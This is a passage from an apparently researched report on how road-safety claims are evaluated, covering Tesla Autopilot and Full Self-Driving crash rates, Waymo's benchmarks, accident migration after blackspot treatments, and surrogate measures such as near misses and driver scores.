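The 14,260 cars with only the later reading added 15 crashes but no miles to the "before" totals. The 8,881 cars with a gap drove about 59 million miles between the two readings, and the regulator left those miles out of both periods. Omitting miles makes a crash rate too high, and here it inflated the "before" rate much more than the "after" rate.

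Mileage is complete only for the 5,714 cars with identical readings. Their crash rate rose 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. These rates are based on 32 and 64 crashes, so the 95% interval for the increase is about 4% to about 140%.

This doesn't show that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous. The data leave out cars that were wrecked before they could receive Autosteer, which makes the "before" rate too low. But some of the earlier miles came before Tesla had enabled automatic emergency braking and similar features, which makes the "before" rate too high as a baseline for Autosteer alone. The data may also be unreliable. In a regression by Quality Control Systems Corp., cars that had driven more miles were less likely to have had an airbag crash, the opposite of what one would expect. The company suggests this may be because crashed cars spend time off the road, but says it cannot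 judge whether the data are trustworthy.

Among the cars with both readings, including those with a gap, the crash rate fell by 11% on the miles the regulator counted. If the missing miles in the gap are split equally between the two periods, the rate instead rose by about 4%. The true split is unknown, so the data support neither the 40% fall nor any other particular figure.

The regulator said it was reviewing the analysis "with interest", according to Insurance Journal (2019). Tesla replied that the data covered only about 1% of the miles its cars had by then driven on Autopilot. That may be a good reason to look at newer data, but it doesn't support the 40% figure. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, described the figure as a back-of-the-envelope calculation by an overworked agency, and said it had taken on more importance than anyone intended.

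Insurance records suggest a smaller benefit. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an American insurance research body, found that enabling Autopilot on the Model S was associated with 13% fewer collision claims but no significant change in other claims, such as those for injuries.

### Autopilot and easy roads

From 2018, Tesla published quarterly crash rates for its cars, counting crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed. Between mid-2018 and early 2021, cars on Autopilot averaged about 28 such crashes per 100 million miles. Cars that drivers steered themselves, with safety features such as automatic emergency braking on, averaged about 49. On those figures, the crash rate was 43% lower with Autopilot.

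Drivers used Autopilot mainly on freeways. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) took the mix of road types from an MIT study that had recorded 25 Teslas, many of them around Boston. Roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph made up 93% of the miles on Autopilot and 30% of the miles without it. Goodall took the difference in crash risk between road types from a national study that had put cameras and sensors in the cars of about 3,500 drivers. Those drivers had 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them.

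In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles on Autopilot. If f is the Autopilot rate on freeways and the rate elsewhere is 2.01f, then

0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f = 23.9

so f is 22.3, and the rate off freeways is 44.9. In the national study, 28% of the driving was on freeways. With that mix, Autopilot would have had 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles. The same steps turn the rate without Autopilot from 48.8 into 49.5. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter shrinks from 51% to 22%, and over all eleven quarters it shrinks from 43% to 10%.

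The 10% is much less certain than it looks, because it depends on the 2.01. That ratio covers all crashes severe enough for a police report, and Goodall chose it as the closest match to Tesla's definition. The national study had 668 such crashes per 100 million miles, far more than Tesla reports. Its rate for crashes with an airbag deployment was 27, close to Tesla's figures, and those crashes were slightly more common on freeways than elsewhere. Putting the study's different ratios into Goodall's formula gives very different answers:

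| Crashes used for the ratio | Per 100 million miles on freeways | Per 100 million miles elsewhere | Ratio | Autopilot's remaining advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or police-reportable | 386 | 776 | 2.0 | 10% |
| Severe only | 160 | 293 | 1.8 | 15% |
| Airbag deployment | 29 | 26 | 0.9 | 47% |

The airbag row is unreliable because the study recorded only about nine airbag crashes. Autopilot's advantage would disappear at a ratio of about 2.3. So the adjustment shows only that road type could explain most of the 43%. Tesla could settle the question by publishing its crashes and miles for each type of road.

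Driver age matters when comparing Teslas with the average American car. In a survey of Tesla owners, 48% were aged 55 to 74, against 27% of licensed US drivers, and fewer than 1% were under 25. Adjusting for age raises Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. Age makes little difference when comparing Autopilot with other Tesla driving, if the same people do both.

Some differences in driving conditions cannot be adjusted for. Drivers often turn Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, which is riskier, and some safety features do not work in rain or snow, so the miles driven with these systems on are easier.

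### Tesla's revised record

In January 2023 Tesla replaced its old crash rates with revised ones, saying it had found duplicate reports, incorrect mileage records and crashes in which no restraint had deployed. It also merged driving with and without active safety features into one category, "not using Autopilot technology".

*A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) compares Tesla's crash rates before and after the revision. The Autopilot rates changed by an average of only 3.6%, but the new rates without Autopilot were close to the old rates for cars with no active safety features on. That is odd, because Teslas turn on automatic emergency braking at the start of every drive, and in a 2016 survey of various makes, 93% of cars with front crash prevention had it turned on.

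Merging the figures for Teslas driven with and without active safety features should give a rate between the two original rates. In most quarters, the new rate was higher than both. It fell between them in the first quarter of 2020, but that would require Teslas to have driven 6.3 times as far without the features as with them, which Goodall considers highly unlikely. One possible explanation is that the new figures omit some of the driving with these features, though Goodall draws no firm conclusion without more information from Tesla.

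Over the same eleven quarters, Autopilot's crash rate is 62% lower than that of other Tesla driving in the revised figures, compared with 43% lower in the original ones. After Goodall's adjustment for road type, the revised figures leave Autopilot an advantage of about 40% instead of 10%. The choice of baseline therefore matters about as much as the adjustment for road type, and outsiders cannot check which baseline is right.

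### Tesla's claims in 2026

Tesla now makes its largest safety claims for Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that still requires the driver to supervise. A letter to the regulator from two US senators, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), lists several of them. Tesla's finance chief reportedly said that a car using the system was ten times safer than a human-driven car, and Musk showed investors and the public a chart claiming 85% fewer crashes. The senators, drawing largely on a Reuters investigation, object to four things:

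- Tesla counts its own crashes when an airbag deploys, but compares them with federal data on crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category. Federal data on airbag crashes also exist.
- It compares its cars with the average vehicle on American roads, which is much older and has fewer safety features.
- It counts a crash against the system only if the system was on within five seconds before impact. The regulator's own reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
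- It relies on data that cars send automatically, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends them.

All four would make the system look safer than it is. The comparison with older vehicles has the same mix problem, but with the age of the car instead of the type of road. A comparison with manually driven Teslas of the same age would remove it, though the difference in roads would remain. The effect of the five-second limit is harder to judge. Some crashes 20 seconds after a driver takes over have nothing to do with the system, but others happen because it left the driver in a bad position.

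Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats* describes the inflation Reuters found as threefold. If that means the human crash rate Tesla uses is three times too high, the claimed 85% reduction becomes 55%. That would still be a large reduction, but it would include any advantage from newer cars.

The senators asked the regulator to require companies to report miles driven, road types, and the data behind any public safety claim. The regulator's crash reports still don't include miles driven.

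### When exposure hides a benefit

So far the mix of miles has mostly made the system look safer than it is, but it can also make it look less safe. In a hypothetical city, people crash twice per million miles in the outer districts and six times in the centre. Three-quarters of all driving is in the outer districts, so the city average is 3 crashes per million miles. A driverless fleet has exactly half the human risk everywhere in the city.

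| | Share of miles in the centre | Human rate for the same miles | Fleet's rate | Reduction against the city average | True reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early service | 10% | 2.4 | 1.2 | 60% | 50% |
| After expansion | 50% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 33% | 50% |

The fleet's crash rate rises by two-thirds, and its advantage over the city average nearly halves, even though its driving has not changed. Someone looking only at the raw rate would conclude that the software had become worse.

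*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) describes a study of Waymo's growth in San Francisco from limited early operations to a commercial service covering the whole county. The areas where the cars first drove had a lower human crash rate than the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars did more of their driving in denser and more dangerous districts, and the crash rate expected of human drivers over the same miles rose to over 30% above the county average.

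The county average crash rate is about 23% too low for these miles. Compared with it, cars exactly as safe as human drivers would look 30% more dangerous, and cars with half the human risk would seem to prevent 35% of crashes instead of 50%. In the early period, the same average would have made the cars look safer than they were.

The correction is calculated the same way as for road types, but with small areas of the map in place of motorways and streets. The method also works for time of day. If a robotaxi fleet does much of its driving late at night, the human accident rate should come from night-time driving, when both the traffic and the drivers are different.

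Evaluators have to recalculate the benchmark as the fleet's driving shifts to different places, because a correction that was right for one year's miles can be wrong for the next. They also need detailed mileage data. Waymo has published its miles by small map squares since late 2024, and Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, know of no other operator that has released comparable data. The data matter because raising the benchmark now works in Waymo's favour, and outsiders can use them to check whether the increase is justified.

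Adjusting for place also doesn't show how safe a fleet will be in a new city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) studies how an insurer should price that risk, using 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. Like empirical Bayes, Jang's method combines each city's own record with data from elsewhere. Even with that many miles, it gave a city's own record only 12% to 46% of the weight. More than 90% of the miles were in three of the four areas, and each software update may have changed the risk, so there is little experience with any one version in any one city.

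## Accidents that move to other places

Drivers who leave a road to avoid a camera can still crash on the road they take instead. Researchers use the term "accident migration" for a rise in accidents at untreated places near a treated one. Where it happens, counts from the treated place alone overstate the benefit, even if they are perfectly corrected for regression to the mean.

### How a treated site can pass accidents on

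The simplest way for accidents to move is for drivers to change routes. Suppose a camera leads 10% of drivers to switch to a parallel road, and accidents on both roads vary with traffic to the power of 0.6. If the roads were equally busy and had 100 accidents each, the camera road would have about 6 fewer and the other road about 6 more. If the parallel road carried only a quarter of the traffic but was otherwise similar, it would have started with about 44 accidents, and its traffic would grow by 40%. It would then have about 10 more accidents, so the total across both roads would rise by about 4.

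Some drivers stay on the same road but brake when they see a camera and speed up once they have passed it, which could move accidents a few hundred metres. Sudden braking can also change the type of accident. At 31 junctions that got traffic lights, right-angle crashes fell by 34% but rear-end crashes rose by 37%, and the total hardly changed, according to the Australian government's *Evaluation of the Black Spot Program* (Bureau of Transport and Communications Economics, 1995).

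The most disputed mechanism is risk compensation, in which drivers offset part of a safety gain by driving faster or paying less attention. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further and argued that drivers keep their risk at a fixed target level, so better roads cannot lower the accident rate per hour of driving. Leonard Evans tested this theory against American crash rates and concluded that it was wrong. Partial compensation is more plausible but very hard to measure.

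### The argument over London's blackspots

In 1984 Boyle and Wright published the first empirical study of accident migration. They examined 133 accident blackspots that 16 London boroughs had treated between 1975 and 1978. Over three years, accidents at these sites fell by 22%, while accidents on the adjoining roads and junctions rose by 10% after allowing for the general trend. Accidents across the 16 boroughs, excluding the treated sites, rose by only 0.6%, so the increase was concentrated near those sites. A 10% rise would cancel a 22% fall if the surroundings had 2.2 times as many accidents as the sites.

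Boyle and Wright suggested that near misses explain why accidents rise near a dangerous junction after engineers fix it. The near misses frighten some drivers, who then drive more carefully for a while, and this keeps accidents nearby artificially low. After the fix, fewer drivers get a fright, so accidents nearby rise to their natural level.

Commercial Motor's *Do accidents move down the road* (1984) reported that Ken Huddart, the Greater London Council's chief traffic engineer, thought there was too little evidence for this. *Accident Migration*, a published comment on the study, noted that the same pattern appeared after treatments that motorists could not see. That counts against the idea that drivers relax because a junction looks safer. It is weaker evidence against Boyle and Wright's own explanation, since an invisible treatment can still prevent near misses.

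Stein made a more serious criticism in 1984, arguing that regression to the mean tends to reduce accidents at sites that have had unusually many and increase them at nearby sites that have had unusually few. McGuigan then estimated this effect from about 10,000 injury accidents in the Lothian region of Scotland. With no real migration, accidents would fall by about 25% at treated sites and rise by about 10% at their neighbours, according to Vogelesang's *Empirical Bayes Methods in Road Safety Research* (1997). Those figures are close to the ones from London.

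Boyle and Wright replied that McGuigan had assumed that authorities treat every site above a certain number of accidents. In practice, authorities treat only a small proportion of them, so many of the untreated neighbouring sites also had high counts, and there was no reason to expect those counts to rise.

In 1987 Maher strengthened the statistical explanation. Traffic flows from one junction to the next, so neighbouring junctions tend to have similar true accident rates. A junction next to a blackspot is therefore probably dangerous too, and if nobody treated it, that may be because it had few accidents for a few years by chance.

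The 1,000 unchanging junctions used earlier show how large this illusion could be. Suppose each junction has a neighbour with the same true accident rate, and the authority gives a useless treatment to every junction with six or more accidents. The untreated neighbours of treated junctions would average 3.1 accidents in the first period and 4.0 in the second, a rise of 31%, compared with 11% for untreated junctions in general.

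Boyle and Wright replied that the authority had treated only a small share of the qualifying sites, and that share matters in this model. If the authority treats a random half of the qualifying junctions, accidents at the untreated neighbours rise by 9%. If it treats a quarter, they rise by 4%. These are extreme cases, because real neighbours are not identical. So chance alone could produce a 10% rise here only if the authority treated at least half of the qualifying sites. Still, Maher reproduced the London pattern in simulated data, and London's junctions need not follow this model.

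Loveday and Jarrett tested Maher's explanation more directly in 1991. If Maher was right, accidents should also appear to migrate from untreated dangerous sites. They compared apparent migration from treated and untreated sites in the London boroughs of Barnet and Brent, and found some inconclusive evidence of real migration in Brent.

### Evidence from other places

Philadelphia provides stronger evidence that accidents can move. Between 1968 and 1972 the city converted 222 junctions where only one street had to stop to all-way stops. Accidents there fell by about half, but a 1976 study concluded that they had only moved around the area. Persaud reanalysed the data in 1987, using unconverted junctions to correct for regression to the mean, and still found that most of the prevented accidents had apparently moved to unconverted junctions. Drivers used to all-way stops may have wrongly expected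 cross traffic to stop elsewhere. Drivers may also have changed their routes.

Fawaz and Mountain (1992) tried to separate real accident migration from regression to the mean on main roads in Cheshire, England. According to the Bureau of Transport and Communications Economics, they found that regression to the mean explained only part of the rise in accidents near treated sites, and that the treatment moved an average of about 0.2 accidents per site per year. In the first year the increase was within 200 metres of the sites. Over two years it extended across the full 500 metres they studied, so it may have reached further.

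If a treatment prevents one accident a year at a site, an increase of 0.2 accidents a year on the surrounding roads would cancel a fifth of the benefit. An increase that small is very hard to detect. If the roads around each site normally have five accidents a year, an evaluator would need about 330 sites to have an even chance of finding a statistically significant rise, even with three years of records before and after treatment.

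Other studies found no migration, or found it only in some places. When planners slowed traffic across part of Berlin in 1980 and 1981, accidents fell there without rising in adjacent areas. In California, adding a lane to a freeway appeared to move accidents in Los Angeles but not in Orange County. Migration probably depends on the measure, and a scheme that covers a whole area gives drivers fewer reasons to change route within it. The Bureau thought the evidence as a whole suggested that migration was real but did not prove it.

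### Elvik's review and the Iron Law

In 1997 Elvik reviewed 36 studies of blackspot treatment and questioned whether treating blackspots had any value at all. The estimated benefit shrank as the controls improved, and the studies that allowed for both regression to the mean and accident migration showed no net reduction in accidents.

Elvik saw this as an example of the "Iron Law" of evaluation, that studies accounting for more confounders are less likely to find a benefit. The American sociologist Peter Rossi used the name for a slightly different claim in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, that the expected net effect of any large social programme is zero. Rossi's "Stainless Steel Law", that better-designed evaluations are more likely to find no effect, is closer to Elvik's point. In *The “Iron Law of Evaluation” Reconsidered* (2003), Rossi called the original paper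 a source of embarrassment and said people had often misused it.

Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a measure, are the best protection against confounding. *Why are there so few experimental road safety evaluation studies* (Elvik, 2021) found that most of the few trials in road safety showed no effect. But the Iron Law is a generalisation about past evaluations and doesn't justify rejecting any particular result. For example, better methods reduced the estimated effect of fixed speed cameras on injury collisions, but the estimates settled around 15%.

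Elvik's finding of no net reduction also has weaknesses. The strictest group of studies was probably small, since researchers had looked for migration in only about half a dozen places by the mid-1990s. Elvik also compared studies of different schemes. If the studies with the best controls happened to cover weaker treatments, they would show a smaller benefit even if the controls made no difference.

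A study can also correct for regression to the mean twice. When an authority gives a useless treatment to the 62 worst of the 1,000 junctions, accidents there fall by 163, and accidents at the other 938 rise by 163. The two changes add up to zero, which is the treatment's true effect. But an evaluator who corrects the treated sites for regression and then counts the whole rise elsewhere as migration would conclude that the treatment caused 163 accidents. To avoid this, the evaluator must correct the other junctions in the same way.

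### Later blackspot programmes

Australia's first federal blackspot programme approved 3,176 projects between 1990 and 1993. A pilot evaluation found that serious injury crashes fell by 50% at 26 sites in Victoria and by 64% at 25 in New South Wales. The full evaluation covered 254 projects across the country and found that deaths at those sites fell by a third and hospital admissions by two-thirds. The Bureau allowed for general trends but made no correction for regression to the mean, arguing that authorities had not chosen sites on their crash record alone. Measuring whether crashes had moved to other places was beyond the scope of the study.

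A later evaluation covered 1,599 of the 2,578 federal projects completed between 1996 and 2003. To limit regression to the mean, the evaluators used crashes between the funding application and the start of work as the baseline. They found 30% fewer crashes with deaths or injuries and 26% fewer with only property damage.

The Flemish government in Belgium identified 809 blackspots from crashes in 1997 to 1999. *Redesigning Black Spots in Traffic* covers 134 junctions that the government rebuilt between 2004 and 2007. It excludes the crashes from the selection years and applies the empirical Bayes method, estimating the trend once from 211 blackspots still awaiting treatment and once from all injury crashes in Flanders. Injury crashes at the rebuilt junctions fell by 24% to 27%, and crashes with deaths or serious injuries fell by 40% to 52%.

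These results make it unlikely that regression to the mean explains the whole benefit of treating blackspots. But they don't contradict Elvik's strictest group, because they aren't corrected for migration. The Flemish researchers counted crashes within 100 metres of each site and assumed that traffic would not change much. If the roads beyond 100 metres had twice as many crashes as the junctions, a rise of 12% to 14% there would have cancelled the benefit.

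### The Chinese camera study's test

The 8.3% reduction reported for machine-learning cameras covers only accidents within 100 metres of a junction. To test whether accidents had moved farther away, Cheng and colleagues also counted those between 100 and 300 metres from the junction, and found no significant change after the police installed a camera.

A 300-metre range is better for detecting some kinds of displaced accidents than others. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 300 metres in about 22 seconds, so most accidents caused by drivers speeding up after a camera would probably happen within this range. But drivers who want to avoid a camera may choose another route well before reaching it, and any accidents they have on a parallel road 500 metres away would be outside the test.

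The test could also have missed a substantial shift within its range. By the rough conversion used earlier, each camera prevented at least 0.12 accidents a month. If the ring around each junction normally had one accident a month, the 138 rings would have had about 1,100 accidents in the roughly eight months of data after installation. If half of the prevented accidents had moved there, the rings would have had about 66 more. The 95% margin from chance in that count is about 65, so the evaluators could easily have found no significant change. Accident locations were also less accurate away from junctions, which makes a shift harder to see.

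Cheng and colleagues found the opposite effect at junctions with only conventional cameras. When the police installed an advanced camera 100 to 300 metres away, accidents linked to violations that only the advanced camera would normally detect fell at these junctions too. The estimate was −0.085 (standard error 0.044) on the same logarithmic scale, and −0.161 (standard error 0.069) with the method designed for cameras that start at different times. The two kinds of camera look alike, and the researchers suggest that drivers learned to be careful near both.

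If so, cameras also benefit nearby junctions. The evidence is only moderately strong, and drivers who respond to cameras they can see may still take more risks where there are none. The test does not fully support the INFORMS headline's claim that the cameras worked "without shifting risk".

### Totals for the whole area

A count for a wider area includes accidents that moved from one place to another within it. The table again uses the example of the 1,000 junctions, with no general trend and a system at the 62 with the worst records. In the second and third cases, the system prevents a fifth of the accidents that would have happened at those 62 junctions.

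| | Accidents at the 62, before and after | Change at the 62 | Accidents at the other 938, before and after | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system does nothing | 450 to 287 | −36% | 1,550 to 1,713 | 0 |
| It prevents 57 accidents | 450 to 230 | −49% | 1,550 to 1,713 | −57 |
| It moves 57 accidents elsewhere | 450 to 230 | −49% | 1,550 to 1,770 | 0 |

A vendor who published results only for the treated sites would report a 49% fall in both of the last two cases. The total for the whole area shows that the system made the area safer in only one of them. The choice of sites doesn't affect this total, because regression to the mean cancels out across the area.

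But the real benefit of 57 accidents is under 3% of the area's total, and the difference between two counts of about 2,000 typically varies by about 63 through chance, so an unchanged total cannot prove that a small scheme failed. Evaluators need separate figures for the treated sites, a ring around them and the wider area, and the size of the ring should depend on how accidents might move. But they generally examine only the treated site, according to *Road Safety Engineering Risk Assessment Part 2* (2010), a guide from Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies.

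Accidents that move distort an evaluation more when they move into the comparison group. Suppose 100 accidents would have happened at the treated sites and 100 at similar nearby sites used for comparison, and 10 move from the treated sites to the comparison sites. The treated sites then have 90 and the comparison sites 110, which looks like an 18% reduction although the total is still 200.

Accidents can move to other times as well as other places. In Waycare's follow-up trial, the reported 18% reduction could have occurred if about a tenth of the crashes had moved from the hours with patrols to the hours without them. That seems unlikely, but Waycare could rule it out by publishing the total number of crashes for all hours. It could also check whether crashes moved to other places by including the next few miles of each corridor and the parallel streets.

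Fleets can also shift accidents to other companies. A haulage firm that uses in-cab cameras to identify and dismiss its riskiest drivers will probably lower its crash rate. If those drivers find work at firms without cameras, some of their crashes will appear in those firms' records instead.

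## What is counted: crashes, near misses, violations and risk scores

Most of the evaluations described so far count accidents, but many claims about AI systems are based on something else, such as near misses at a junction, drivers holding a phone, harsh braking or a safety score. Road-safety researchers call these surrogate measures because they stand in for accidents.

Accidents are rare, so it may take years to get a useful count at a single junction, while software that tracks every vehicle can record many near misses there in a week. An AI system also collects near-miss data as part of its normal work, whereas the police or insurers usually hold accident records. The vendor therefore often supplies both the system and the data used to judge it.

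*How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) defines two common measures of a near miss. Time-to-collision is the time left until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and direction. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a car crosses a pedestrian's path one second after the pedestrian has left it, the post-encroachment time is one second. Analysts count the events in which the measured time is below some threshold.

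A surrogate measure can stand in for accidents only if it predicts them, so that roads or drivers with more near misses also have more accidents. The system's effect on accidents also has to be predictable from its effect on the measure, so that a given drop in near misses leads to a known drop in accidents. Hard braking can meet the first condition and fail the second. Roads with a lot of hard braking tend to have more crashes, but automatic emergency braking prevents crashes by braking hard, so a fleet that installs it could record more hard braking and have fewer crashes.

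A system can also reduce near misses by a lot and crashes by only a little. Suppose a city has 100,000 near misses a year, of which 90,000 are mild, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a crash, and 10,000 are severe, with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The city can then expect 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 crashes. A system that removes half of the mild near misses cuts the total by 45% but prevents only 4% of the crashes, while one that removes half of the severe near misses cuts the total by 5% and prevents 46% of the crashes.

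### Do surrogate measures predict crashes?

The evidence is best for hard braking. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) compared hard-braking rates, taken from vehicle and smartphone sensors, with police-reported crash rates on road segments in California and Virginia. Segments with more hard braking tended to have more crashes, even after adjustment for road class, ramps and changes in the number of lanes. This supports using hard braking to find dangerous roads. But because the braking data came from recent months and the crash data from several earlier years, the study doesn't test whether crashes fall on a road when hard braking falls.

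*Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a study that found a strong correlation between hard braking and 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight junctions with traffic lights. Eight junctions are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If the estimate were 0.75, the 95% interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.95.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *2026 Safe Mobility Conference Proceedings* (2026) summarizes several talks, given in Seattle that spring, on how driving behavior relates to crashes. Jason Anderson of Portland State University mapped sudden braking and swerving from connected vehicles against known crash hotspots and concluded that such data can complement crash records. Richard Sharp of Cambridge Mobile Telematics, which works with this kind of data, called risky driving a leading indicator of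 crashes. Neither summary reports how strongly these behaviors are related to crashes.

Near misses are harder to count than hard braking. Soheil Keshavarz of the University of Washington told the conference that they have no universally accepted definition and that thresholds such as time-to-collision can't reliably capture them on their own. To test commercial video software at two junctions, Keshavarz's team asked trained reviewers to watch the footage and vote on each event. In a comparison reported in *HERMES* (2026), software measured post-encroachment time more robustly than time-to-collision, but both measurements were less reliable than those based on accurately known vehicle paths.

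Samsara's report gives harsh-event, phone-use and crash rates for eight industries, which allows a rough check of whether the first two track crashes across fleets. Ranking the industries by harsh events and by crashes gives a rank correlation of about 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. For phone use the correlation is about −0.26. Mining, oil and gas fleets have 8% fewer harsh events than the average fleet but 106% more crashes. The eight industries use different roads and vehicles, so harsh events may still predict crashes within one fleet, but a low harsh-event rate doesn't show that one kind of fleet is safer than another.

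### Does the effect carry over?

The best test of near-miss counts is a safety measure with counts of both near misses and crashes. Traffic signals that give pedestrians a few seconds' head start over turning cars come close. Bellevue, near Seattle, recorded 42% fewer near misses between drivers and pedestrians at 20 junctions with these signals, while Seattle found 48% fewer turning collisions with pedestrians at 300 junctions, according to The Urbanist (2022). Planetizen's *NYC Pedestrian-Focused Traffic Signals Reduce Injury Crashes by 33%* reports on a Columbia University study. A presentation in the AAA Foundation's proceedings reports a reduction in crashes of only 13%.

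According to the same presentation, more visible crosswalks reduce pedestrian crashes by up to 40%. The City of Bellevue reports that high-visibility markings there cut conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians by 56%.

Fewer near misses seem to go with fewer crashes, but the size of the effect is uncertain. If crashes respond to other signal changes as they did to head starts, a 45% fall in near misses could mean 14% to 51% fewer crashes. Part of that range comes from differences between the cities and in which crashes they counted.

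Over 30 months, Samsara customers with at least 175 vehicles cut phone use by 96% and harsh events by 69%, but their crash rate fell by only 37%.

Speed is a stronger surrogate than most because average speed has a known link to injuries, which Allsop used to check the British cameras. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, presented early results from San Francisco's speed cameras at the Seattle conference. The share of vehicles over the limit at camera sites fell 7 percentage points, from 33% to 26%. Relative to a weighted mix of sites without cameras, the drop was 5.2 points (95% interval 3.9 to 6.6), so about a quarter of the raw fall would probably have happened anyway. Raifman measured speeds with data from vehicles, independently of the cameras. Estimating how many injuries the cameras prevented would still require average speeds.

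### Bellevue's signals

Bellevue is now testing signals that react to people in real time. Lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, and video cameras track everyone at the junction. The signals give slow walkers more time and can light up a "no right turn on red" sign when someone is crossing. Fehr & Peers' *Understanding AI's Role in Transportation Safety* (2026) reports that near misses involving pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users fell by more than 45%. Fehr & Peers, a consultancy, worked with the city on the crosswalk study, and its article lists two city officials as contributors.

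The city's own slides, *Real-Time Traffic Signal Safety Interventions in Bellevue* (2026), present the results more cautiously, as "preliminary" and measured "after 2 weeks". They report 42.9% fewer near misses with the turn signs and 51.5% fewer with longer walk times. The pilot covers seven junctions and five kinds of intervention, but the slides give results for only these two, without any counts.

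As with Waycare's 17%, the percentages are hard to judge without the counts. A drop from 7 near misses to 4 is a 42.9% fall, and so is a drop from 70 to 40. The 95% interval runs from an 83% fall to a near doubling for the smaller counts, and from a 16% fall to a 61% fall for the larger ones. A 51.5% fall could be a drop from 33 to 16, with an interval from a 12% fall to a 73% fall.

Two weeks is also short enough for the weather or a school holiday to change how many people cross, so the city would need to report near misses per crossing. The sensors sometimes mistook shadows, glare or tyres for pedestrians. The city uses video to check whether the system intervened at the right moments, and the near-miss counts need a similar check. Some real reduction is still likely, since holding cars back while people finish crossing directly removes the conflict between them.

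Crash counts don't always settle such questions. According to the same article, San Bernardino, California, installed signals that briefly hold cross traffic on red at 49 junctions when an approaching driver may be unable to stop. Total crashes fell by 50%, or 98 a year. Right-angle and rear-end crashes, the two types the system targets, fell by 45%. All other crashes must therefore have fallen by more than 50%, although the system was not designed to prevent them. The city also chose the junctions along three of its highest-risk corridors. Regression to the mean or some other change probably explains much of the fall.

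### Offences in the West Midlands

In March 2026, authorities in England's West Midlands put AI cameras outside two fire stations for two weeks to spot drivers using phones and people without seat belts. The West Midlands Combined Authority's *“Belt up and switch off” Mayor issues urgent warning*, published in October, reports almost 19,000 images of violations. The figures for the two sites total 19,145 potential offences.

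About 90% of these potential offences (17,225) concern seat belts. Wearing a belt reduces injuries but doesn't prevent collisions, so these offences can't be used as a measure of accidents, though they are relevant to deaths. Only the 1,920 potential phone offences are directly connected with crashes.

The announcement doesn't include the number of vehicles that passed. If 10,000 passed each camera a day, 19,145 potential offences would be about 7 per 100 vehicles, and at 20,000 a day they would be about 3 per 100. People checked a sample of 8,024 images, but the authority doesn't say how many the software got wrong. A commuter who passed unbelted every working day could also appear ten times in the count.

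Nobody was fined, and the authority presents the exercise as a way to understand the scale of the problem, without claiming that it reduced accidents. The count could serve as a baseline. If the cameras return with enforcement, offences per vehicle at the same sites would show whether drivers there had changed their behaviour.

Fines would be a poor way to measure whether fewer drivers use their phones. Police in the West Midlands fine about 2,000 motorists a year for using a phone, and two cameras flagged almost as many cases in two weeks. If police start fining drivers flagged by these cameras, recorded offences will rise steeply even if phone use falls.

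### A score of 98 for an automated truck

Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, announced that its software had scored 98 out of 100 on a driver-safety scale produced by Nauto, a company that sells AI cameras to fleets. The score tied for first place among more than 1,000 commercial fleets. Kodiak's chief executive said the result supported the belief that its software is "already among the safest drivers on American highways". Fox News called the result "proof that technology can deliver real-world safety".

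Kodiak, a Nauto customer, asked Nauto for the evaluation, according to FreightWaves' *Kodiak's virtual drivers ace a human safety test*. The score has four parts.

| Part of the score | Kodiak | Average fleet without Nauto's safety technology | Top human fleets using Nauto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive driving | 100 | 62 | 97 |
| High-risk driving (collisions, near collisions and collision warnings) | 100 | 97 | 99.5 |
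| Traffic violations | 100 | 43 | 93 |
| Aggressive driving | 95 | 67 | 93 |

Driving software doesn't look at a phone, so it gets a full attention score whether or not it notices a stopped car. Programming it to obey the speed limit is also easy. Only the high-risk part of the score includes collisions, and the average fleet already scores 97 on that part.

Nauto says that collision rates fall by 21% on average for every 10 points a fleet gains. By that relationship, Kodiak's score of 98 would imply 56% fewer collisions than the average score of 63 for fleets without Nauto's technology (0.79^3.5 ≈ 0.44). But Nauto derived the relationship from human drivers, who crash when they are distracted or speeding. Automated trucks may crash for other reasons, such as misjudging an unusual object, which a score for human habits may not measure. The score could therefore be a poor predictor of Kodiak's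 crashes even if it predicts human crashes very well.

Nauto's chief executive, Stefan Heck, told FreightWaves that judging an automated truck on its serious collisions would take billions of miles. A behaviour score doesn't solve that problem. The announcement doesn't say how many miles Kodiak's trucks drove for the evaluation.

### When the recording changes

Even a count of real injuries can change without any change on the road. British police used to decide for themselves whether an injury was "slight" or "serious". About half of England's forces switched to new software around the start of 2016, and London's police adopted a similar system. Officers now pick each injury from a list, and the software assigns the severity. A broken arm, for example, always counts as serious.

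Early analysis suggested that this added between 5% and 15% to the number of serious injuries recorded in Great Britain, according to the Department for Transport's *Guide to severity adjustments for reported road casualties Great Britain*. Many forces had not yet switched, so the average increase among those that had must have been larger. The effect also varied a lot between forces. Recorded serious injuries rose markedly in London, while the trend in Durham was more stable. Durham's old system was very similar to the new one, and its police had few enough casualties to check the severity of each one extensively.

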